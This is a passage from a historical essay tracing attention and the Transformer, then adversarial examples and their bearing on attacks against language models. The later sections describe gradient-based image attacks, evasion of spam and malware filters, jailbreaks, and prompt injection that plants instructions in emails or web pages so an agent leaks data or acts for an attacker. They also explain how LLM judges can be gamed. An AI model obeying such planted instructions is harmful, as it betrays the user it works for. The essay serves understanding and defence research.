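Suppose the network is translating "the black cat" into French and has already produced "le". The next word should be "chat", and the scores might be 2 for "cat", 1 for "black" and 0 for "the". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the vectors for "cat", "black" and "the" were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their weighted average would be (0.76, 0.33), which is mostly "cat" with some of the other two words mixed in. For the next word, "noir", the network computes new scores, and "black" should get the largest weight. This is the same calculation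 that turned predicted rewards of 2 and 1 into a 0.73 chance of preferring the first Atari clip, but with three options instead of two.

The network learns which French word corresponds to which English one without being given the matching pairs. Because it weights the source words, every small change in a score slightly changes the output, so ordinary training can adjust the scoring network along with the rest of the model. If the network had to pick exactly one source word, a tiny change in a score would usually leave the choice unchanged, and training would have no indication of how to adjust the scores.

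The network must score every source word again for each word it produces, so a 40-word sentence with a 40-word translation takes 1,600 scores. Bahdanau and colleagues called this a drawback, though not a severe one in translation, where most sentences have 15 to 40 words. But they wrote that it "may limit the applicability of the proposed scheme to other tasks".

### Translation scores with and without attention

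The team compared networks with and without attention on English-to-French translation, using the same data and training procedure. They trained one pair on sentences of up to 30 words and another on sentences of up to 50. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the words and short phrases of a machine translation match a human one.

| System | All test sentences | Sentences with only known words |
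|---|---|---|
| No attention, trained on up to 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| Attention, trained on up to 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| No attention, trained on up to 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Attention, trained on up to 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| Attention, up to 50 words, longer training | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Attention added between 7 and 9 points in every comparison. The networks' vocabulary was limited to the 30,000 most common words of each language, which is why they did better in the second column. On the sentences in that column, the best network slightly outscored Moses, which was also trained on an additional 418 million words of text.

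The results by sentence length matched the team's diagnosis. Without attention, translation quality dropped steeply as sentences got longer. The attention network trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline even at 50 words or more. In one long test sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, the network without attention departed from the original meaning after about 30 words, translating a phrase about the doctor's status as a health care worker as "based on his state of health". The network with attention translated the phrase correctly. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of attention, since the attention network also had a larger, two-directional encoder, but a larger encoder alone would not obviously explain why the gap widened with length.

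A reader comparing the papers of late 2014 by score would still have chosen a different method. According to the lecture slides *Attention & Transformers*, Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google reached 34.8 on the same language pair by combining five large recurrent networks without attention. Attention could easily have looked like a way to get respectable results from a small network, and therefore unnecessary for researchers with enough hardware.

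### An intern's third design

Bahdanau described the origins of the idea in an email that Karpathy published in December 2024. According to Turing Post's summary, he came to Bengio's laboratory as an intern and was at first sceptical about representing a sequence of words as a vector. He worked on translation with Cho, earned a PhD offer, and then looked for a way around the bottleneck.

His first design, which borrowed from an earlier model by Alex Graves, had two cursors, one moving through the source sentence and one through the translation. He gave it up because it suited translation poorly and he could not have built it before the internship ended. The second design moved both cursors forward at the same pace. It worked, but it was inelegant and in effect assumed that both languages use the same word order. Then he thought of letting the decoder learn where to put the cursor. The idea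 came partly from translation exercises at school, in which his eyes had moved back and forth between the two texts. He recalls that this design worked on the first try, and that the team hurried to publish because they knew Google's group was somewhat ahead.

Bahdanau called the network RNNSearch. By his account, Bengio added the word "attention" to the paper's conclusion in one of the final passes. Turing Post checked the paper and found the word three times in a single passage on the fourth page, but not in the conclusion. The error is harmless, but it shows that people can misremember details after ten years even when they have no reason to distort them. The other parts of Bahdanau's account that can be checked against the paper are correct. The paper calls the method a "soft search" nearly throughout and reports that each network was trained on a single graphics processor (GPU).

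### Graves, Weston and Schmidhuber

Others had parts of the same idea. Bahdanau and colleagues pointed to Graves's 2013 handwriting generator, which used weights to keep track of its place in the text. It could only move forward through the text, which suits handwriting but not translation between languages that order their words differently. Researchers in computer vision had built networks that attend to parts of an image, starting with Hugo Larochelle and Geoffrey Hinton in 2010, and Bengio says his group knew of this work. In October 2014, a month after the translation paper, Graves and colleagues posted a paper on Neural Turing Machines, a design that never came into wide use, and Jason Weston and colleagues posted one on Memory Networks. Both designs let a network look up information in a separate memory. Bahdanau says neither influenced his group, and the dates support him.

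Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of recurrent networks, makes a much older claim. In 1991 he described a network that learns to program the weights of another network, which he called fast weights. The first network produces pairs of vectors, now known as keys (k) and values (v), and adds their products to a table of weights W:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

Multiplying the table by a new vector q then gives

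Wq = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … + vₙ(kₙ·q)

The result is a sum of the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches q. This is attention without the softmax. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that the 1991 method is formally equivalent to a simplified kind of attention that other researchers had recently proposed. Sebastian Raschka, an author of machine learning textbooks, recommends the 1991 paper in *About LayerNorm Variants in the Original Transformer Paper* as an early approach "fundamentally similar to modern transformers". Schmidhuber goes further and calls the method the "first kind of Transformer", a claim that akmaier examined in *Five Months in Munich* in 2026.

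Turing Post replied that Schmidhuber had very similar ideas long before the famous papers, but did not coin the term or make the method work, and that nothing shows he influenced the 2014 paper. This reply is compatible with the mathematics, which concerns who had the idea rather than where Bahdanau got it. The methods also differ in how much they can store, which matters for the problem of 2014. The table W stays the same size however many pairs the network adds, so its capacity is limited, and Schlag and colleagues identified this limit in the modern versions too. Bahdanau's network kept every source vector, so its memory grew with the sentence.

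### "Nearly obvious", and not foreseen

Two of Bahdanau's later statements seem to conflict. He wrote that he lacked the foresight to see that attention could serve "as the core operation in representation learning", meaning the main step by which a network builds an internal description of its input. He also called attention a nearly obvious idea that only required GPUs to become fast enough.

The first statement deserves more trust because it does not flatter him and the 2014 paper supports it. The paper's conclusion presents the method as a promising step towards better machine translation and "a better understanding of natural languages in general", and names rare words as a future challenge, but does not mention building networks out of attention. The warning about other tasks also supports the statement.

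The second statement was made in hindsight, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. It has some independent support, because Graves, Weston and the vision researchers were all working with similar mechanisms within a few years of one another. The 1991 paper also fits the claim about hardware, since the basic mathematics was available for more than two decades while few people had a use for it. But Bahdanau tried two other designs before this one, so it can't have been obvious to him in the spring of 2014. The most defensible reading is that somebody was likely to put a learned weighted average into a translation network at about that time, which is a much weaker claim than that the importance of attention was obvious.

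### From an attachment to a whole design

Translation researchers adopted attention over the next few years. In 2015 Minh-Thang Luong and colleagues tried simpler ways of computing the scores, including the dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. They got record results by combining several networks, but concluded only that attention was better "in many cases", such as translating names and long sentences. By 2016 Google's neural translation system used attention.

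Nearly all of these systems still combined attention with a recurrent network. One exception was a 2016 model that Ankur Parikh, Jakob Uszkoreit and two colleagues built at Google. Uszkoreit has recalled that he wanted to try the approach on bigger tasks, but his collaborators preferred to put what they had into Google's products. If so, even some of the people who had seen attention work without recurrence did not expect much more from it.

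Uszkoreit found other collaborators. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) credits him with proposing to replace recurrent networks and starting the effort to test the idea. The paper's model, the Transformer, kept the encoder, the decoder and the attention that connects them, and still produced a translation one word at a time. It used no recurrence and no convolution, an alternative to recurrence that combines neighbouring words.

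In its place they used self-attention, which relates each word of a sentence to the others. Uszkoreit (2017) explained it in *Transformer*, an announcement on Google's research blog, with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". To build a new vector for "bank", the network compares it with every other word, and "river" can receive a high weight, so that the new vector reflects a riverbank instead of a financial institution. A recurrent network would have to read word by word from "bank" to "river" before it could resolve the ambiguity. The Transformer repeats the operation in six layers, each working on the vectors from the one before. Bahdanau says he missed this use of attention.

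Each word's vector gives rise to three others. A query represents what the word is looking for, a key represents what it offers for comparison, and a value is what it contributes to the average. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of each query and key. The division by √d was new. If the numbers in a query and a key vary independently with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d, so for d = 64 it typically has a size of about 8. Suppose that three dot products come out as 16, 8 and 0. Softmax would give the first a weight of 0.9997 and leave almost nothing for the others. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training stalls in this situation, because small changes in the scores barely alter the weights. Dividing by 8 turns the scores into 2, 1 and 0, with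 the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the earlier example.

The Transformer also runs eight attention operations, or heads, side by side in each layer, so that different heads can pick up different relations between words. A version with one head scored 0.9 BLEU points lower than the eight-head version, and one with 32 heads also scored lower. The Transformer also adds a pattern of numbers marking each word's position. A weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, so without these numbers the network would process "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" identically.

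### Why removing recurrence sped up training

A recurrent network can't compute its state after word 50 until it has the state after word 49. A GPU can do thousands of calculations at once, but it has to process the positions in a recurrent network one after another. Within a self-attention layer, the comparisons between pairs of words don't depend on each other, so the GPU can do them all together as one large matrix multiplication.

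The decoder must predict each word from only the words before it. During training the correct translation is already known, so the network can predict all positions at the same time, provided that the later words are hidden from each prediction. Vaswani and colleagues hid them by setting their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. The trained model still has to translate new sentences one word at a time, and Vaswani and colleagues listed making generation less sequential among their goals.

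Self-attention also needed less total computation than recurrence on short texts. For a text of n words and vectors of length d, a self-attention layer takes on the order of n² × d operations and a recurrent layer n × d². With d = 512, self-attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for 50 words, the same number for 512 words, and about ten times as many for around 5,000 words. "Attention Is All You Need" suggested that in very long texts each word could attend only to nearby words.

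The smaller of their two main models trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs and scored 27.3 on translation from English to German, ahead of every earlier system, including combinations of several networks. It used about a third as much computation as the competitor that used the least. The larger model trained for three and a half days and scored 28.4, more than 2 points above the previous best. From English to French, the smaller model fell short of earlier systems, while the larger one set a record for a single model, with its score given as 41.8 in the abstract and 41.0 in one passage of the text. Models with more weights generally did better. Vaswani and colleagues described this "as expected" and did not pursue it.

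### What the reviewers and the authors predicted

The first of the three reviews that NIPS published contains one of the clearest correct predictions in the records of that year's conference. The reviewer called the paper a clear accept and said the work was "already the talk of the community", with many people trying to reproduce the results. The reviewer predicted a significant impact on language processing "almost instantly", reasoning that models for turning one sequence into another were so influential that a large improvement would spread quickly. The reviewer also said that none of the techniques was strikingly novel in itself, but saw combining them and getting the details right as the achievement. In the same year, two reviewers of the Atari paper had treated a similar lack of novelty as a weakness.

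The reviewer gave a reason for this prediction and had spent a lot of time reimplementing the method, so it was more than a guess. But it was less independent than it looks, because the paper had been online since June and the reviewer was partly reporting existing enthusiasm.

The other two reviewers made no forecast. The second praised an "entirely novel architecture" and asked for a formal definition of the multiple heads and a separate test on long sentences, where the design was supposed to have an advantage. This reviewer put the improvement at about 1 BLEU point. That figure is consistent with the scores of 27.5 and 41.1 that Vaswani and colleagues reported in the abstract in the conference's records, so the reviewers probably saw somewhat weaker results than later readers did. The third reviewer found the paper easy to follow and hoped for a more in-depth version. The paper was not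 among the three that received the conference's best paper awards.

The Transformer's authors also applied it to parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure, and with little adjustment it did better than all but one of the earlier systems they compared it with. In their conclusion they planned to extend it to images, audio and video. This was a broader prediction than the first reviewer's, and none of the reviewers looked beyond language. Papers often end with such plans, but by the end of August Uszkoreit reported that the team had already begun work on images and video, and they had released their code.

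Bahdanau recalls telling his labmates, as soon as he saw the Transformer paper, that recurrent networks were dead, though no document from 2017 confirms this. Mat Kelcey, an engineer at Google at the time, doubted that the project would work and has since called this the biggest incorrect prediction of his life.

### Attention in the models of 2025 and 2026

ICLR (2025) made Bahdanau's paper, which it had published ten years earlier, the runner-up for its Test of Time award. It called attention "a cornerstone of modern deep learning" and the foundation of large language models. The winner was Adam, a training algorithm that Vaswani and colleagues also used.

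Researchers have tried hard to replace the standard Transformer, mostly because of the amount of computation it needs, which the 2014 paper had listed as a drawback. A text ten times longer requires a hundred times as many comparisons. The writer Gwern surveyed the proposed variants in 2023 and found that none had displaced standard Transformers in more than a few niches. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, argues that the Transformer's worst limits are mathematical and that better engineering won't remove them. The essay quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who expects someone to find a new design that improves on Transformers as much as they improved on recurrent networks.

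So far the successful alternatives have mixed attention with other operations. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, use full attention in one of every four layers and an operation that needs less computation in the other three. That operation belongs to the family that Schlag and colleagues traced back to 1991. Its memory has a fixed size, so the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but it can lose details. The layers with full attention can still look up any earlier word. Designers of these models face the same trade-off as in 2014, and they have kept some of Bahdanau's remedy. The companies behind the leading closed models publish little about their designs, so outsiders can't say exactly how much full attention those models contain.

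Even people who knew how far attention had come were unsure whether it would last. The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush publicly bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model would still lead on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. In Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market on the bet, traders at one point put the chance that it would at 64%. One trader had stopped betting against it after concluding that researchers would turn from new designs to new training methods.

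### What readers could have known in 2014 and in 2017

A careful reader in 2014 could have seen that the problem was important. Cho and colleagues had measured the loss in quality on long sentences, and the same compression would hurt any other task with long inputs. The reader could also have formed a reasonable opinion of the method, but only for translation, where attention had raised scores by 7 points or more on a single GPU. There was little evidence about its value elsewhere. The best neural translation score belonged to a system without attention, and attention's inventors thought the computation it required might limit it to short sentences.

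By the end of 2017, the case for the Transformer was strong. It translated better than its rivals after less training, ran well on the hardware companies were buying, improved with size and worked on a second task with few changes. Its uses were also partly foreseeable. Language processing was a safe prediction, and images and audio were plausible ones, but no one was predicting chat assistants. That would have required guessing that a Transformer trained only to continue text would pick up many other abilities, an idea OpenAI began to test with its first GPT model in 2018.

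## Adversarial images and the security of deployed models

In December 2013, nine months before the attention paper, seven researchers posted a study of what image classifiers learn. They showed, among other things, that they could make a network mislabel a photograph by changing it too little for a person to notice. Readers soon worried about attacks on self-driving cars and security systems. Much of the research on such attacks now concerns chat assistants and agents, which attackers often target with ordinary sentences. Attention's influence on deployed AI is easy to trace because engineers built it directly into language models. The influence of the work on altered photographs is less direct, and may have depended more on people and their testing methods than on the finding itself.

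### Two findings in one paper

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first examined single units, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. Researchers had tried to interpret a unit by collecting the images that gave it the highest values. If these all showed white flowers, they called it a white-flower unit. The team found that this method worked just as well for random mixtures of units, whose top images also had something recognisable in common. They concluded that units carry meaning together rather than individually.

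They also took correctly labelled images and searched for the smallest change to each that would make the network choose a particular wrong label. According to *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's (2017) history of the field, the team wanted to see which features mattered to the network, and expected to find large changes to the background or the object's shape. Instead, the changes were almost invisible, and the search succeeded on every image they tried. In one set of altered photographs, the network labelled every picture an ostrich.

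Other networks often misclassified the same altered image, including networks with a different design or different training images. This ruled out the simplest explanation, that the errors came from random quirks of each network. An attacker might therefore not need access to the network under attack, but Szegedy and colleagues did not present the work as security research, and none of the 13 works they cited was about security. They suggested also training networks on the altered images, which brought the error rate of a small digit-reading network below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best standard technique they mentioned.

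### Spam filters and malware detectors

Spammers had been altering inputs to fool classifiers for about a decade. Early spam filters gave each word a weight and added the weights. Biggio and Roli date research on these attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a message past such a filter while keeping the message readable. In 2005 spammers began putting their text into images, and when filters began extracting text from the images, spammers added visual noise. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning could be secure, and in 2007 NIPS held a workshop on the subject.

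*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, appeared at a conference in September 2013 and online in 2017. It dealt with classifiers that give each file a score g, positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious file x₀ and looks for a version x that solves

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

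where d measures how much the file has changed and d_max is the most the attacker can afford to change it. The team solved this by following the gradient, which indicates how the score responds to a small change in each feature. Szegedy and colleagues also relied on gradients. Biggio and colleagues considered an attacker who can't see the classifier as well, and who trains a substitute on similar data and attacks that instead. They showed that their attack easily evaded detectors of malicious PDF files, even though an attacker can add content to such a file but not remove it.

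Two of the co-authors, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, had believed the opposite earlier in 2013. They had attacked their own PDF detector, succeeded with only 0.025% of malicious files, and guessed that its nonlinear design protected it. Biggio's group correctly suspected that the attack had been too weak for that kind of classifier.

The two groups made almost the same discovery within months, but they asked different questions. A security researcher wants to know how badly an attacker can mislead a system, and a real attacker would change the input as much as possible to produce a confident mistake. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know how sensitive a network was, so they looked for the smallest change that would cause an error. Biggio and Roli complained that later researchers treated small changes as part of the definition of an attack, and that many wrote as if the field had begun in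 2014. Anyone who knew the earlier work could have predicted in 2013 that people would attack deployed neural networks, because people were already attacking deployed classifiers, but few machine learning researchers seem to have known that work.

### Many small changes that add up

Early explanations of the altered images blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the opposite, that the networks are too linear. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

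output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and every weight has a size of 0.1, some positive and some negative. An attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change moves the output by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 in the same direction, so together they move it by 1.0. With only ten inputs, the same tiny changes would move it by 0.01. In general the shift is

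shift = ε × m × n

where ε is the change to each input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so n is large, while each pixel changes no more than before. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. With 1,000 inputs, they would typically move the output by only about 0.03.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build deep networks from nearly linear components because these are easier to train. If this near-linearity explains adversarial images, a single calculation of the gradient should be enough to find which way to push each pixel, without a slow search. When they tried this, a well-known network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after changes about as large as the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can record.

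"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports tests on handwritten digits in which each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A deep network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Changes this large are visible, but people can still read the digits easily because they are essentially black ink on white paper. Averaging twelve networks hardly helped, and the combination still got 91.1% wrong. Training on altered digits cut the deep network's error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9%, though it remained highly confident when it was wrong. In another experiment, the same kind of training lowered the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, which gave researchers with no interest in attackers a reason to read the paper.

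The linear account also explained why the same altered image fools many networks. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that fools one tends to fool another. When the deep network and the simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

Later evidence counts against the theory in its strict form. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its altered version did not lie in the same region, within which the network behaves exactly linearly, and that networks were less linear along the direction of the attack than along random directions. The theory's arithmetic may still be a fair approximation, because small changes can add up even if the network's response is not exactly linear. The paper attributed the theory's popularity to the effectiveness of the attack derived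 from it. The attack and the training method both outlasted doubts about the theory, so a reader in 2014 could have judged their value without knowing whether the theory was true.

### What people made of it from 2014 to 2017

Commentators suggested possible harms within months. In May 2014, mikejuk asked in a post on the technology forum Slashdot, *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net*, what would happen if a self-driving car mistook a pedestrian for a clear road. Commenters replied that Google's cars used laser measurements rather than neural networks, and that a car sees so many frames that misreading one would hardly matter. Another, who seemed to know neural networks, found the result only slightly surprising. *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* (KDnuggets, June 2014) listed criminal detection, security devices and banking as areas of concern. These were guesses about where companies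 would use image classifiers, and nobody gave an example of an actual attacker.

Specialists were more interested in why the altered images caused errors. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University on 13 November 2014. Shalizi's *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* treat the altered images as evidence that networks and people perceive images differently. He suggested that the network was doing exactly what its designers had trained it to do, which was to classify images like those in its training collection. Even ten million images leave enormous gaps between them, where nothing forces the network to behave smoothly. He also noted that much larger random noise did far less damage than the deliberate changes, which fits the arithmetic that Goodfellow and colleagues published the following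 month. David Choi, who was in the audience, came close to their explanation when he asked whether this was a general phenomenon in very high dimensions.

The notes contain nothing about security. Shalizi remarked that somebody should try the experiment on a support vector machine, a popular older type of classifier, which Biggio and colleagues had done more than a year earlier. Shalizi put the notes online only in 2019, with additions made after the meeting, so they are not a perfect record. But he called them painfully obsolete and left the remark in, which suggests he did not tidy them up much. They are good evidence that well-read statisticians could discuss the 2013 paper without knowing that a security literature existed.

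By 2017, specialists shared the worry about cars. Krakovna (2017), in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, reported that altered images could now fool networks even after being printed and photographed, and that this had disturbing implications for a car's ability to recognise pedestrians. She also noted that an altered image might fool a second network but seldom made it give the wrong label the attacker had chosen. If one network took a school bus for a crocodile, there was at most a 4% chance that another would do the same. Her overall impression was that attacks were still ahead of defences but that defences were starting to catch up. This was a reasonable reading of that year's papers, but it turned out to be too optimistic.

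### The 2018 dispute over realistic attackers

By the middle of 2018, well over fifty papers had studied defences under nearly the same rules. The attacker receives a random image that the network labels correctly, and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and two colleagues asked which real attacker would have to obey these rules. They could not find a convincing example of a product or service whose attackers could succeed only with undetectable changes.

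They went through the usual examples. A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over, and self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. An attacker can rewrite all of a malicious program as long as it still does its job. Somebody streaming a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because viewers will tolerate that. An intruder who must get past both a face-recognition camera and a guard would do better with a good disguise than with special glasses that fool only the camera.

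Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best available defence for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks under the usual rules. It failed every time they altered the background while leaving the digit readable. Even drawing a random line across the image fooled it after a median of six tries. Its designers had never claimed it would stop such attacks, so they hadn't made an error, but its success under the usual rules was little evidence of how it would perform against a less restricted attacker.

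Many defences increased the number of mistakes on ordinary images, and the paper's authors disagreed about whether this made a system less secure. Four of them thought it did, since an attacker could keep submitting ordinary images until one failed. Goodfellow argued in a separate passage that an attacker cares whether a mistake is easy to find and repeat, which the error rate on ordinary images doesn't measure. In a footnote he defended research on small changes as basic science that might later have implications for security. He and his colleagues had meant the small-change rule as a toy problem that was easy to score. They had hoped that a solution would work elsewhere too, but by 2018 the best solutions had not.

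The critics were right about attackers, and companies seem to have shared their doubts. *Ares* (2022), which introduced a simulation of attackers and defenders, cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples, but one respondent commented that the subject "looks futuristic". *Ares* attributes such doubts partly to the unconvincing attackers in most research. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (2022), Nicholas Carlini, who had done much to establish the small-change rule, accepted much of the critics' argument. He wrote that attackers can often make very large changes or invent an entirely new input, and that his best-known paper should have acknowledged this.

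Goodfellow's footnote has also held up fairly well, because researchers learned from the toy problem how easily they could deceive themselves. By 2018, Carlini and his collaborators had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. They could show this only because researchers had agreed on what counted as a successful attack.

### From altered pixels to planted instructions

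*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), published at the 2026 ICML conference, compared the old research on adversarial images with attacks on language models. One such attack is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Another is prompt injection, which plants instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

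Neither attack requires a small change. Limiting the size of the change made sense for images, because if an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, the network is right to answer "dog". Instructions for making a weapon are harmful however the request is worded, so attackers can write anything they like. Most of the prompt injections that Rando and colleagues discuss were written by hand. In November 2026 AIhub, a news site about AI research, summarised a study that found the biggest safety risks of agents may come from carefully planned conversations rather than single malicious messages.

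The gradient-based methods of 2013 and 2014 have been less useful against text. An attacker can't adjust a word slightly, as they can a pixel's brightness, so the gradient offers much less guidance. According to Rando and colleagues, automatic methods usually produced gibberish, and human experts still found stronger attacks. For prompt injection, they cite 2022 posts by Riley Goodside and Simon Willison, who were experimenting with written instructions. People would very probably have discovered prompt injection even without the earlier research on adversarial images.

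The critics of 2018 had described an attack much closer to prompt injection. In their scenario, an attacker gets a voice assistant to unlock a door or buy something by hiding a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement. The attack works because the device can't distinguish its owner's requests from other sounds. An agent that reads a stranger's email can similarly follow instructions that its user never gave. The critics weren't sure that the scenario was realistic, since the assistant might reply aloud and reveal the attack. They also credited earlier experiments with hidden voice commands by Carlini and colleagues. Still, they had identified the essential weakness more than four years before ChatGPT, by asking what attackers want rather than how they can alter pixels.

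Goodfellow defined an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. This definition isn't limited to images or to changes of a particular size, so it also covers instructions planted to attack a language model. That breadth makes the concept a good one, but the attack on language models is not an application of the earlier discovery.

### Testing against an adversary who adapts

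Security researchers test a defence by assuming that the attacker knows about it and will design an attack to get around it. They learn little from testing it against an attack designed for another system, as Šrndić and Laskov found with their PDF detector. Machine learning researchers were slower to adopt this practice. Many proposed a defence, tested it only against existing attacks, and reported that those attacks failed.

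Carlini and his adviser tried to change this in 2016 with a paper on how to test such defences properly. They submitted it to a European security conference, which rejected it. Carlini recalls a one-sentence early review telling them to send it to a machine learning conference, though he no longer has the text. He quotes final reviewers who judged that the paper had "no real insights" and lacked a clear motivation for studying the security of machine learning. A few reviewers liked it. Another security conference published it, and by 2022 it was the sixth most cited paper ever published at a computer security conference. The critical reviewers were wrong about its influence on research, but their complaint about motivation was close to one that Gilmer and colleagues made about the whole field two years later.

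*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Goodfellow and seven others, turned the habit into written advice. It gave the threat from real attackers as one reason to test defences, and the large gap between people and machines as another. A network could outperform people on ordinary images but do worse than the least informed person on altered ones. The advice is not specific to images, and it seems to be the part of this research most useful for language models. For example, a company that trains a model to ignore planted instructions needs to know whether the model will also ignore instructions written by somebody who has studied that training.

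But researchers now find that question harder to answer. A computer could search for the worst-case image and count the wrong labels, but with text somebody has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and researchers usually leave that to another language model. Rando and colleagues note that some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless or useless. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can also get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks the judge misses. A model that refuses every request would be safe but useless, so testers also have to measure helpfulness. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so two groups may be testing different systems under the same name.

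Developers can reply that newer models are harder to attack than older ones, and Rando and colleagues accept that this may generally be true. They see possible progress against typical attacks, but hardly any against the best attack anyone can devise. They also consider the view that the difficulty is a good sign, because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones. Their recommendation partly reverses the one from 2018. They argue that work on real systems is valuable for exposing dangers, but that scientific progress needs small, precisely defined problems, and that even the small-change problem for images remains unsolved after a decade.

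Both recommendations make sense for their time. Researchers in 2018 could measure the problem, but no attackers cared about it. Many attackers now target language models, and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the problem there.

Several of the researchers also joined or founded AI companies. Carlini and Javier Rando, the first author of the 2025 paper, work at Anthropic. Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, helped found OpenAI, and another 2025 paper, led by Zaremba, is part of the evidence that newer models are harder to attack. Researchers often change subjects, so this doesn't prove that the image work was necessary. But by the time companies had chat assistants to protect, the image work had given them researchers who had spent years breaking defences, including their own and their colleagues'.

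### Awards and the role of luck

Two conferences have since honoured this research. ICML gave its 2022 Test of Time award to a 2012 paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, according to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022). The paper is about poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a classifier's training data. Biggio recalled in his award lecture that earlier work had dealt with simple models in spam filtering and network security, and that the three wanted to know whether a more advanced classifier was vulnerable too. The committee praised the paper for starting a thorough investigation of the problem.

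ICLR (2024) named the paper by Szegedy and colleagues runner-up for its first Test of Time award. The committee said the paper had helped start research on both attacks and defences, and connected it with the growing use of neural networks in real applications. The citation covers the half of the paper that had since become famous and doesn't mention the finding about single units, with which the paper began.

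Carlini attributed most of his paper's success to luck. He chose the subject in 2016, when people knew enough about it to ask clear questions and many easy ideas were still available. Deep learning was fashionable, so his work attracted attention that similar work on older classifiers had not. He admitted he hadn't read any of that earlier work, and thought somebody else would have written an equally good paper if he hadn't. He also called citations a terrible measure of impact, because his paper had more than papers that had changed cryptography and computer security, even though it had not altered how people build or use computers.

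He published these reflections in August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT's release, and did not mention language models. He was writing about one old paper, so the omission proves little about what he expected. But it fits the other evidence that the people who knew this research best still thought of it mainly in terms of classifiers.

### Which harm made the work matter

Fear that altered images could fool cars and cameras helped turn a puzzle about perception into a research field. It gave researchers a reason for their work that reviewers and journalists could understand, and Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in the two years before their history. The fear did much less to make the subject important to companies. The critics of 2018 could not match the usual rules for attacks to any real attacker, and some practitioners still considered the threat futuristic years later.

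Language models changed this because they take instructions in the same form as the material they read, and because agents can act on those instructions. An attacker who fools an image classifier gets a wrong label, which is useful only if another system relies on it, while one who manipulates an agent may obtain private information or get the agent to send an email. Anthropic's 2026 tests of prompt injection reflect the harm a manipulated agent can do, which nothing in the 2013 paper pointed to.

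A third harm was real throughout, since spammers and malware authors were evading deployed classifiers before anyone altered an ImageNet photograph. The researchers who studied them had the more accurate picture of an attacker. In 2013 someone could have used their work to predict, with good reason, that people would attack any widely used learning system if they stood to gain from it, and that prediction covers chat assistants. The evidence for singling out the paper by Szegedy and colleagues was weaker. Its finding was startling, and the same altered images fooled one network after another, which suggested a general weakness. That was good reason to expect the paper to occupy researchers for years. Someone who predicted that it would matter to companies because of self-driving cars would have picked the right paper, but for a reason that has so far mattered much less than the manipulation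 of language models.

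## Scratchpads and the making of reasoning models

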